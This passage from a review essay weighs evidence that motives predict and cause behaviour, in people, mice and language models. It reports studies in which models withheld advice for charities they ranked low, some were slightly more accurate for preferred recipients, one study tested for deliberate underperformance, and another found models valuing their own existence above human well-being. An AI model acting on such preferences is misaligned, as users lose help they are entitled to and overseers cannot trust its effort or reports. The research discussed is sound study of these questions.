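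The experiments support the causal claim more directly than the predictive one. To forecast behaviour, we also need to know how intentions compare with past behaviour as predictors. De Wit and colleagues cite diary studies in which intentions were weak predictors of actions that people had repeated many times. A person's intention is more useful for predicting whether she will book a health check than whether she will have her usual coffee.

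### Ability and motivation compared

We can see whether motivation is the main influence on what people do, or one of several, by measuring it and another possible influence in the same people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 samples, totalling 11,283 people, that all included measures of mental ability, motivation and performance. Some of the motivation measures covered lasting tendencies, such as striving for achievement, and others covered people's goals or the effort and time they put into a particular task.

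Ability had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance and motivation had one of 0.21, so they explained only 7% and 4% of the variance. These correlations are probably too low, because random measurement errors weaken them and because employers turn away weaker applicants, so the people they hire differ less than the people who apply. After correcting for both problems, Van Iddekinge and colleagues put the correlations at 0.44 and 0.29, or 19% and 8% of the variance. Ability and motivation were almost unrelated, with a corrected correlation of 0.07.

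How ability and motivation compare depends on the setting. The table gives the corrected correlations, and its last two columns divide the variance that ability and motivation explain together.

| Setting | Correlation with ability | Correlation with motivation | Variance both explain | Ability's share | Motivation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.31 | 0.33 | 24% | 50% | 50% |
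| Training | 0.45 | 0.15 | 24% | 83% | 17% |
| Simulated work in a laboratory | 0.59 | 0.37 | 46% | 71% | 29% |

On the job, motivation predicts performance about as well as ability does, but it explains only about 12% of the variance. In training, ability is a much better predictor than motivation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues suggest that this may be because nearly all new employees try hard. If so, motivation may help all of them without predicting who will do best.

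Ability predicted objective measures of performance, such as test scores and sales, better than it predicted supervisors' ratings, whereas motivation predicted both about equally well. Most studies of job performance used ratings, which helps explain why ability predicted job performance no better than motivation did. More recently, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) also reported only a modest link between ability and job performance. The observed correlation was 0.16 in 153 samples from this century, close to the 0.18 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found before corrections.

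Intelligence clearly predicts school achievement better than motivation does. Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath (2018), in *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement*, combined 74 studies with 80,145 people. Achievement had a correlation of 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation. Together they explained 24% of the variance in achievement. Kriegbaum and colleagues attributed two-thirds of this to intelligence alone and a sixth to motivation alone, and either could explain the rest. Motivation therefore adds little to a forecast once we know a pupil's intelligence, because it alone explains only 4% of the variance.

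Even this may overstate how well motivation predicts behaviour. Kriegbaum and colleagues found that pupils' expectations of success predicted achievement better than the value they placed on it. A pupil may expect to do well in maths because she has always done well in it. Her expectation then partly reflects her ability, and it may predict her results even if she doesn't much care about them.

### Whether ability and motivation add or multiply

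A correlation might underestimate the importance of motivation if ability has no effect without it. Many textbooks teach that performance is ability multiplied by motivation. On this view, someone with no motivation achieves nothing, however clever she is, and motivation matters most for the most able people. If the two add instead, each has an effect regardless of the other, and a less able worker can compensate by trying harder.

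Van Iddekinge and colleagues found little evidence that ability and motivation multiply each other's effects on performance. Adding the product of the two to a formula that already summed them raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only from 0.56 to 0.58. For each standard deviation of extra ability, performance rose by 0.22 standard deviations among people with low motivation and 0.25 among those with high motivation. Ability mattered noticeably more for motivated people in 23 of 67 separate analyses, noticeably less in 17, and about the same in 27. The product accounted for 12% of the explained variance in published studies but only 2% in unpublished ones, so the published literature may exaggerate its importance.

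Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, objected that this may misread the statistical method. In their thought experiment, a strong man who would rather play video games won't lift a barbell, and neither will a paralysed man who badly wants to. An additive formula wrongly predicts some performance from each man because he has either the strength or the motivation.

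Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* (2021) that such cases don't arise at work, because employers don't hire people with no physical ability for physical jobs, and employees with no motivation tend to leave or get fired. They also applied the test their critics preferred to 69 datasets, and the product was not statistically significant in 90% of them. But a single study is often too small to detect a small effect, so this result is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems.

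A simple calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose output really is ability times motivation, both average 10 on scales that start at a true zero, and both have a standard deviation of 2. If a worker's ability is 10 + a and her motivation is 10 + m, her output is:

(10 + a) × (10 + m) = 100 + 10a + 10m + am

An additive formula captures everything except the last term, am. If ability and motivation are unrelated, the variance of 10a is 10² × 2² = 400, that of 10m is also 400, and that of am is 2² × 2² = 16. The additive formula therefore misses only 16/816, or about 2%, of the variance, even though output is purely the product of ability and motivation. It fails badly only near zero, where there are few employees to study.

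In this example, though, an extra point of ability adds 12 units for a worker with a motivation of 12 and 8 units for one with a motivation of 8, a difference of 50%. In the real data, the difference was only about 14% (0.25 against 0.22). So if ability and motivation do multiply, either motivation must vary less than in the example or researchers must be measuring it poorly.

The scale used to measure performance can also hide a multiplicative effect of ability and motivation. Domingue (2022) warns that estimates of such effects can be biased when the outcome doesn't have the measurement properties that the statistical model assumes. Suppose doubling a worker's ability always doubles her output, from 4 to 8 if she is poorly motivated and from 8 to 16 if she is highly motivated. A supervisor who gives one more point for each doubling will raise her rating by one point in either case, so the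 effects of ability and motivation will appear to add. If this were the main explanation, we would expect objective measures to show more multiplication than ratings. But Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that the product of ability and motivation accounted for less of the explained variance with objective measures (4.5%) than with ratings (17.9%).

An additive model predicts employees' performance well enough. But these studies can't show what happens when motivation is completely absent, so they neither support nor refute the claim that motivation is necessary.

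### Whether better measures would help

People may predict their own behaviour badly because they report their motives badly. They don't always know why they do things, and a job applicant has good reason to exaggerate how hard she works. Random error lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from random error. If a questionnaire and a performance rating both have a reliability of 0.72, a true correlation of 0.29 will appear as 0.29 × 0.72 = 0.21. The reliabilities are only for illustration, but the two correlations are the corrected and observed figures for motivation in Van Iddekinge and colleagues' study. The corrected correlation already allows for random error, so such error can't explain why motivation accounts for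 only 8% of the variance in performance.

The correction doesn't help if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing. Applicants who exaggerate by different amounts may give the same answers a month later, so the questionnaire will look reliable even though it measures honesty as well as motivation. This problem is worse when motives are vague, as Murayama and Jach argue many are. Van Iddekinge and colleagues add that researchers rarely measure effort directly, especially in real workplaces. They also often lacked the information to correct for the fact that employers had already selected motivated applicants, so some of their figures for motivation may be too low.

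More specific measures of motivation predict performance better. Motivation for the task in hand had a corrected correlation of 0.37 with performance (14% of the variance), compared with 0.23 (5%) for lasting tendencies such as achievement striving. But some of the specific measures recorded how long people spent on the task, which is already behaviour. If we know that a trainee studied for six hours, we may be better able to predict her exam result, but we still wouldn't know whether she was interested in the subject, afraid of failing or used to studying in the evenings.

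Choices may also be a better test of motives than performance is. An ability test can help predict how well a pupil will do in a maths exam, but not whether she will spend Saturday doing maths or playing the guitar. Motives should have more of an advantage over ability in predicting such choices, but the studies of ability and motivation barely examine them.

If researchers can't measure motives well enough, the claim that motives predict behaviour is untested rather than confirmed. They could test it more fairly by inferring what people want from their real choices between activities, instead of from questionnaires, and then forecasting what the same people do in other settings over the following months.

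## Whether a language model's stated preferences affect its work

Preferences are easier to study in language models than in people, whom researchers may have to follow for months and who remember their earlier answers. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions in separate sessions, so that no answer affects the next, then give it some work and check whether its answers predict how well it does. Two groups did this and seem to disagree. Nahum and colleagues (2026) concluded that motivation organises what language models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models do no better work to get outcomes they prefer.

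### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Zhou and Ackerman's method comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes were short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt showed two of them and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers also asked each question with the options swapped, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

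A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(0.5) is 69% and Φ(1) is 84%. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1.2, a hamster 0.8 and a goldfish 0.4, all with a variance of 0.32. The model should choose the parrot over the hamster 69% of the time, since 0.4 ÷ √0.64 = 0.5, and the hamster over the goldfish just as often. It should choose the parrot over the goldfish 84% of the time. If it chooses the parrot over the goldfish only half the time, no set of utilities will fit its choices well.

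Utility functions described the preferences of large models better than those of small ones. Large models were also more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some rankings were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

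A language model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people usually rank them, or because it always answers in the role of the same assistant. Choosing "A" also requires no work and does not bring about the outcome it stands for. To find out whether a model's ranking is more than a pattern in its answers, researchers have to test whether it affects anything besides the model's answers to similar questions.

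### Ratings that go with better work

Nahum and colleagues tested five models of the GPT-4o generation on 1,305 small tasks, from writing programs to planning holidays. Before each task, they asked the model to rate its motivation out of 100. The models gave high ratings to most coding tasks and low ones to tedious tasks such as counting from one to a billion. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

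The ratings were also stable. When the researchers asked for them again in a new session, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88. For most models, the two ratings of a task differed by about 5 points on average, though for Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, they differed by 16.

In another version of the question, models also rated how interesting, challenging and valuable each task was, how confident they were that they could do it, and how much they feared doing it badly. Ratings of interest, challenge and value tended to rise and fall together, and Nahum and colleagues called this group "want". Confidence and lack of fear formed a second group, which we can call "able". Both groups helped predict the overall motivation rating, so a high rating partly reflects an expectation of doing well.

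The models then did the tasks, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including accuracy, effort and attention to detail. The ratings they gave before the task correlated at 0.33 with the average score, accounting for 11% of its variance. The ratings they gave afterwards correlated at 0.41, accounting for 17%, but by then the model's answer was part of its prompt. The model may have given itself a higher rating when the answer looked good.

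Nahum and colleagues point out that these correlations are about as large as those in studies of people, but the two are not quite comparable. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' figure of 0.21 came from comparing many people, usually within one kind of work, whereas Nahum's team compared many tasks done by the same model. A closer human parallel would be to ask one employee to rate every task in her job description and then see which ones she does well.

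Some of the tasks were also impossible or forbidden. Up to 18% of the list involved physical actions, which a language model can't perform, or requests it should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. When models explained their lowest ratings, they often used words such as "physical", "illegal" and "unethical". This could produce much of the correlation on its own. Suppose a model can do 80% of the tasks, which it rates 80 on average and for which it scores 5.5. It can't or won't do the other 20%, which it rates 20 and for which it scores 4.5. Within each group, ratings have a standard deviation of 15, scores have one of 1, and the two are unrelated. The correlation across all the tasks is still:

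(0.8 × 0.2 × 60 × 1) ÷ √((15² + 0.16 × 60²) × (1² + 0.16 × 1²)) = 9.6 ÷ 30.5 = 0.31

These invented scores show that a correlation of about 0.3 is possible even if, among tasks the model can do, its ratings don't predict how well it does them. They don't show that the real correlation arose this way, but Nahum and colleagues could check by recalculating it without the impossible and forbidden tasks.

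### Choosing between tasks

The ratings also predicted which tasks the models chose. Nahum and colleagues drew up 1,500 pairs of tasks and told each model to choose one task from each pair and do it. On average, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher than the other, although the model had given the ratings in separate sessions. The strength of the link varied between models. Based on fitted curves, the chance that a model would choose a task it had rated 10 points above the other was about 55% for Llama 3.1, 75% for GPT-4o and 78% for GPT-4o Mini.

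The prompt told the models to do the task they chose, but the software stopped them just before they started. The models couldn't have known this would happen, so their choices are still evidence of which task they would have started. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked harder on a task they chose than on one they turned down.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that models make strong and stable choices about how to spend their time. They avoided tedious tasks, and a comparison with creative tasks showed that they weren't just avoiding long ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Post-training can't easily explain some other preferences, such as an aversion to tasks from real estate and retail. Ratings and choices together make a reasonable case for the predictive claim, at least for predicting which task a model will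 take up.

### What encouragement changes

If the rating reflects a state that makes a model work well, raising the rating should improve the work. Nahum and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt. Eight sentences were meant to motivate the model, for instance by promising it a $1,000 reward, and two to discourage it. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o, which also did the scoring.

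| Added sentence | Motivation before the task | Overall performance (1–7) | Effort (1–7) | Length of answer (words and parts of words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 5.77 | 5.83 | 512 |
| A $1,000 reward | 92.5 | 5.48 | 5.58 | 461 |
| A threatened loss of money | 94.5 | 5.64 | 5.83 | 598 |
| A threat of punishment | 96.1 | 5.32 | 5.40 | 391 |
| The task is probably too hard | 85.8 | 5.52 | 5.75 | 482 |
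| The task is meaningless | 67.0 | 5.16 | 5.15 | 305 |

Six of the eight motivating sentences raised GPT-4o's rating, but all eight lowered its performance. The threat of punishment produced the highest rating and the worst performance. Even the sentence saying that the task was probably too hard raised the rating slightly. Most of these differences are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if the rating measured a cause of good performance.

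None of the motivating sentences significantly improved the overall performance of GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 or Mistral 7B. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when the prompt described the task as a competition, scoring 5.53 instead of 5.46. Effects on effort were more mixed, and some models wrote longer answers when threatened with losing money.

The sentences had a much larger effect on the models' choices. When Nahum and colleagues attached the $1,000 reward to one of two tasks, the models chose that task 81% of the time on average. When they described one task as futile, the models chose it 12.5% of the time. The models therefore preferred the money, but it was not an incentive in the sense used for the runner and her medal, because offering it did not reliably make them work better.

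Discouragement had a clearer effect on the work. Telling the models that a task was meaningless lowered their effort, their performance and the length of their answers. Nahum and colleagues call this a causal link between motivational framing and behaviour. The discouraging sentence did cause the change, but that doesn't show that it worked through a motive. It ends with the claim that there is "no point in trying hard", and a model that follows hints in its prompt would do less without having lost interest in the task.

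### Changing only what is at stake

Zhou and Ackerman designed their experiment to separate preferences from instructions. They had each of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting various policies. They fitted utilities to most of the choices and used those utilities to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least 89% of the time for every model and kind of outcome.

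One matched pair of prompts shows how the next step worked. GPT-5.4 mini gave saving 60 giant pandas a utility of 1.70, near the top of its ranking of animals, and saving one cockroach −2.21, near the bottom. We can put each outcome into the same prompt:

1. Both prompts tell the model that it is entering an essay competition, and both give the same topic.
2. One says that if its essay wins, a sponsor will pay to save 60 giant pandas from dying. The other says that the sponsor will pay to save one cockroach.
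3. Both tell the model not to mention the competition or the sponsor in the essay.
4. The model writes one essay for each prompt.
5. Three other language models compare the two essays without knowing what was at stake, once in each order, and the majority decides which is better.

If the model wants to save the pandas and this affects its work, the panda essay should win more often. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with 8,400 pairs of prompts. For each pair, they took one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

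They used the same tasks and judges to test three other changes to the prompt. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the judges preferred the work produced with the first prompt.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
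| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, whereas the instruction to try harder worked in 25 of them. The interval includes small effects, but a win rate above about 54% would be hard to reconcile with the data. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of these comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate for preferred outcomes is only about half a percentage point above 50%.

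Telling a model to try harder made its essays about 17 words longer and its vocabulary less common, while a preferred outcome added 0.3 words. The size of the preference also made little difference. The preferred outcome won 49.6% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the smallest difference in utility and 57.3% in the tenth with the largest, but the rate did not rise steadily in between, and the overall trend was not statistically significant. Ackerman attributes the 57.3% figure to policies, where models seem to have written worse for those they disliked, not better for those they liked.

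Models did produce worse work when the prompt mentioned a harmful outcome than when it mentioned no outcome, especially for grant proposals, where those written with a harmful outcome won only 29.9% of the time. These results exclude cases where a model refused to write anything. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, without consulting any model's own ranking.

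### How both findings can be true

Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what would happen if the model did it well. Suppose a model rates explaining a piece of code at 90 and counting to a billion at 10, and does the first well and the second badly. Its ratings predict its performance, but the difference may come entirely from the tasks, because the model has seen a great deal of explained code and can't write a billion numbers. The ratings don't imply that the model would explain the code better if we offered to save 60 pandas in return.

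Ackerman similarly suggests that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will perform. This fits Nahum and colleagues' finding that the overall rating reflects confidence as well as interest. Pupils' expectations of success, which Kriegbaum's team studied, may predict exam results for the same reason.

The two studies also agree where they overlap. Nahum's promise of $1,000 changed the outcome but kept the task the same, and it led models to choose the paid task without reliably improving their work. So the evidence linking ratings to performance comes from comparing different tasks, and the link mostly disappears when researchers keep the task the same and change what is at stake.

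This counts against the causal claim, at least for preferences of this kind. Hunger changes several of a rat's behaviours together, but a model's ranking of pandas above cockroaches predicts very well only which the model chooses when asked. The ranking doesn't seem to improve the essays the model writes for pandas, as it should if it were a general motive.

The instructions and roles that did improve the work fit more easily into Marks and colleagues' account, in which the prompt helps determine which character the model plays. A world-class essayist writes better than a skilled one, regardless of how motivated each is. The instruction to try harder may also have indicated what kind of text the researchers wanted. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so a model that interpreted "try harder" as "write more" would have won more often without being any more motivated.

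### Objections to the null result

The models could do better than they did with the ordinary prompt, since telling them to try harder had easily improved their work. Zhou and Ackerman compared work done for preferred outcomes with work from the same ordinary prompt. Work done for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, with an interval from 45.7% to 51.4%. Preferred outcomes therefore didn't improve the work, and the reason can't be that the models were already doing their best.

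Telling the models to try harder helped, so they had not been giving every essay their full effort, unless the instruction worked only by telling them what kind of text to write. This also answers a subtler version of the objection, that a model may have no reason to hold back effort. If so, it should do its best even to save a single cockroach, and we would expect no difference between the two essays.

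The objection is stronger for tasks with a single correct answer. Zhou and Ackerman ran smaller checks on several such tasks, including programming problems. The models solved 57.7% of the problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for one they ranked low and 57.3% for none. Models may well perform as well as they can on such problems by default, so the writing tasks are the better test.

The models may also have disbelieved the story. An essay competition whose prize is the rescue of one cockroach is not very plausible, and people wouldn't work hard for a prize they thought was fictional either. Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the models' work. He adds that the models rarely expressed suspicion when they reasoned in writing before answering. Letting them reason also didn't change the result on the essay task.

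This reply is good but not decisive, because post-training may make a model give short, guarded answers whenever dangerous words appear in the prompt, whether or not it believes harm would follow. An experimenter could test this by reversing the stakes, so that winning the competition would stop the harmful project. A model that wanted to prevent the harm should then write better than usual. If it still wrote worse, the words alone would probably be the cause, and the effect would be closer to a habit than a motive.

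Zhou and Ackerman also have no human data for comparison. We don't know whether people would write noticeably better essays for 60 pandas than for a cockroach, and some probably wouldn't. A conscientious translator takes the same care over a letter for a charity as over one for a tobacco company, though she would much rather help the charity. Developers train assistants to help every user properly, so a model might have learned to keep its preferences out of its work in the same way. Ackerman agrees that human data would be useful, but says collecting it was beyond the project's budget.

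A model that had learned to keep its preferences out of its work would still have them. But they would be of little use for predicting how well it helps users, and disturbing rankings would be weaker evidence of dangerous behaviour. The models Zhou and Ackerman studied ranked some nationalities and religions above others, yet showed no sign of working harder for the ones they favoured.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

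In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied five leading models, which they did not name. They wanted to know whether a model might deliberately underperform to serve its own ends, which it could hardly do unless its preferences influenced its behaviour.

The researchers first asked the models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and ranked the recipients by how often each was chosen. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate sessions, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice closely followed their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were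 0.80 to 0.91.

This shows that a model's preferences can appear in its advice to users who never asked about them. But "Which should I give to?" is similar to "Which do you prefer?", and the user's message acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer from their own preferences. Good advice about charities also depends on judging which ones are better. A model could recommend the same charities it prefers because both answers draw on that judgement, even if it has no wish for a particular charity to receive the money.

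Refusals are less directly relevant to the original question. The models often declined to give advice, and the researchers counted the attempts needed to get an answer. All five models refused more often when asked about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The effect was especially strong when both recipients ranked low. A user interested in such a recipient would get less help without knowing why.

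Controversy could explain part of this. For three of the models, 27–30% of refusals involving the least preferred recipients included an appeal to neutrality, compared with 1–2% for the most preferred. Post-training may have led the models both to rank controversial organisations low and to avoid taking sides on them, in which case the ranking would predict refusals without causing them.

The researchers' accuracy test most resembled Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A user asked for help with yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One tended to be less accurate for preferred recipients, and the other two showed no significant relationship between preference and accuracy.

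The effect was smaller than the correlations suggest. Slama and colleagues found accuracy differences of under 1 percentage point, or fewer than 95 of the 9,427 questions behind each accuracy figure. With that many questions, chance had little influence on the figures, so even tiny differences showed up. On longer tasks, where the models had to take many steps to find information or solve computer security problems, the researchers found no evidence that preferences mattered, but an effect as small as the one on reading questions could easily have gone unnoticed there.

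Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, and they accept that these might behave differently. The models Slama and colleagues tested also acted on their preferences far more when giving advice than when doing a task, which gives some reason to expect the same pattern in leading models. But Slama and colleagues asked the models to answer with as little reasoning as possible. A model that thinks at length about the consequences of its work has more opportunity to act on a preference, and Zhou and Ackerman checked for this only in essays.

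Preferences may not even carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games, where the result also depends on what a partner does. The models gave more weight to the partner's winnings and to the environment in their answers than in the games. Watching a model play is therefore a better guide to how it will treat a partner than asking it, which would make it look more generous than it is.

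## Whether internal states set the direction of behaviour

The preferences that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to models' answers barely affected the models' work. Some other internal state that their questions didn't reveal might still control that work. Researchers can look for such a state by recording activity inside a brain or a network, changing that activity and seeing whether behaviour changes. This tests whether internal states control behaviour more directly than self-reports from people or models do.

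### Four checks

Thirst is a good example of what to look for. If a mouse's thirst is a motivational state of the kind the causal claim requires, it should pass four checks:

1. Researchers can read it out. They can tell from the mouse's brain activity alone whether it is thirsty.
2. Changing it changes behaviour. If they switch thirst on in a mouse that has just drunk its fill, the mouse drinks again.
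3. It affects many behaviours at once. The mouse drinks more, works harder at a lever that delivers water and responds more to signs of water.
4. It persists. The mouse stays thirsty when there is no water in sight, until it drinks.

The first check is the weakest, because a brain or a network may contain information that it never uses. The nerve cells that move a mouse's tongue pass the first two checks, but they control only one movement. A loud bang can make a mouse freeze, stop eating and prick up its ears at the same time, but the effect soon ends.

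Even a state that passes all four tests may lack direction. Alertness, for example, can last for hours and makes an animal quicker at almost everything, whatever its goal. A motive should also favour one outcome over others, as thirst makes a mouse choose water over food.

### Thirst across the mouse brain

Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, kept 21 mice short of water and taught them to tell two smells apart. Licking a spout produced water after only one of the smells. The mice licked after that smell on nearly every trial until they had drunk enough, which took about 226 trials on average, and then ignored it. The researchers kept presenting the smells for about 78 more trials, which let them compare a mouse's response to the same smell when the mouse was thirsty and when it wasn't.

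Over 87 sessions, the researchers recorded the activity of 23,881 brain cells in 34 regions. In thirsty mice, the smell that signalled water set off activity in the regions that process smell within about 150 milliseconds. The activity reached every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, before the first lick at 860 milliseconds. Once the mice had drunk enough, the same smell produced only a brief response.

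Before each smell, when the mouse had nothing to respond to, activity in 35% of the cells also depended on how thirsty it was. The researchers trained decoders, which work like the probes used on language models, to tell from this activity whether a mouse was thirsty. Given one trial with a thirsty mouse and one with a sated mouse, a decoder trained on one recording from the smell regions would pick out the thirsty one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The underlying pattern hardly changed when a smell arrived, and it faded only as the mouse drank its fill. Thirst therefore passes the checks on reading out and persistence.

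To change the state, the researchers gave seven mice a light-sensitive protein in the cells that detect the body's need for water. Once the mice had stopped drinking, the researchers used light to switch these cells on. The mice started licking again after the right smell, doing so on 94% of trials, compared with 97% when they were naturally thirsty. They stopped when the light went off. Activity across the brain also moved back towards the thirsty pattern, and 67% of the cells that had become less active as the mice drank now became more active.

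This is strong evidence that a small group of cells controls the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the brain-wide pattern does, because the light changed the pattern and the licking together. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the widespread activity is for, and that a task this simple probably needs only some of the regions. In a few regions at the front and back of the cortex, the decoder still classed the mouse as sated while it was licking for water.

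The mice in this experiment had only one thing to do, so it can't show whether thirst affects many behaviours. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* reports that in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, switching on a related group of cells made mice drink and press a lever for water, and faster stimulation produced faster pressing. Technology Networks' *Neurons Encoding the Homeostatic Drive to Drink Found* reports that silencing the cells stopped thirsty mice from drinking. The mice would also press a lever to pause the stimulation, so the state was apparently unpleasant. Hull's drive theory predicts this, but researchers found the opposite with cells that made mice eat, which the mice worked to switch on. Incentives may have replaced drives in the theory of hunger but not in theories of all other motivations.

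Thirst passes all four checks in mice, but Allen and colleagues say the brain-wide pattern could be a more general form of arousal that several needs share. Recording the same regions in hungry mice could show whether the pattern is different. The evidence on people is less direct. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* traces a similar chain from a region that detects the need for water to large networks involved in the intention to drink. It relies on brain scans and statistics, so it bears on the first check but not the second.

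### People who rarely start anything

Some brain injuries impair the initiation of behaviour more than its direction. The French neurologists Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described patients who rarely begin anything on their own, a condition they called auto-activation deficit. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* says such patients tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking. Their emotional reactions are weak and short-lived, and some report that their minds are empty.

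They can still respond to other people. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that outside stimulation temporarily reverses the inactivity, which otherwise improves little over the years. People with Parkinson's disease can have a similar form of apathy. According to *Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease*, they do little on their own but react normally when someone instructs them.

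These patients behave as we would expect if intelligent behaviour requires a goal, although their behaviour seems at first to refute the necessity claim. Suppose a man sits in silence all morning, showing no sign of wanting to use his intelligence, and then correctly answers a difficult question about history. He plainly hasn't lost his intelligence, but the question also gave him a goal, which was to answer it. When he is alone, he has hardly any goals and does hardly anything intelligent.

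The syndrome does count against a stronger claim, that an intelligent system must generate its own goals. The man can take his goals from whoever is talking to him. However, he learned history before his injury, when he presumably had ordinary interests and ambitions, so we can't tell from his case whether someone who had never had goals of his own could have learned as much.

Many of these patients also have trouble with planning and self-control, so part of their inactivity may come from being unable to organise what they do. The few patients who have the behavioural problem without any measurable loss of thinking ability are therefore more informative. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) discusses a model by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois that treats the two problems as separate kinds of apathy,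 with a third kind in which emotions no longer guide action.

Auto-activation deficit usually results from damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* attributes the deficit to the disruption of a circuit that connects these structures with the frontal lobes. Damage there reduces movement, speech, thought and interest together, sometimes for years, which supports the idea that one system affects many behaviours. But the damage seems to weaken nearly all goals alike, so it is better evidence about what starts behaviour than about what directs it.

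A language model also does nothing until someone prompts it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point out that a network of this type works only "in a reactive mode", without the spontaneous activity of a resting brain. They add that a model does have a kind of loop while it writes, because each word it produces becomes part of its input. So if models have motives, we should expect to find them while a model is working on something.

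### A map and a plan inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for signs of a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, the OpenAI model that detoured for useless keys. They gave it each grid as text and asked for one move at a time. Before looking inside the model, they checked that it was responding to the task rather than to the layout of particular grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

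They then recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason in writing, and trained a probe to use these activations to identify whether each square contained the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 76% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, got 39% right on the same grids, so the model apparently encodes the map nonlinearly.

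The map was also blurred, because the probe often labelled squares next to the goal as the goal too. It correctly labelled the goal square itself in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size. When Arghal and colleagues took only the probe's best guess, that guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids.

This blurring may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the map recovered by the probe had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues therefore attribute many of the errors to a poor map rather than to the lack of a goal. Some of these moves must match the map by chance, though, because on an open grid up to two of the four possible moves lead closer to any given square.

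After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%, and the goal became harder to locate. A different probe, trained to recover the model's next ten moves, predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66% using those from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. But the earlier activations were better for predicting five moves in a row. With them, the probe got the whole sequence right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing (0.25⁵). The model seems to represent a rough route before reasoning and the next move more clearly afterwards.

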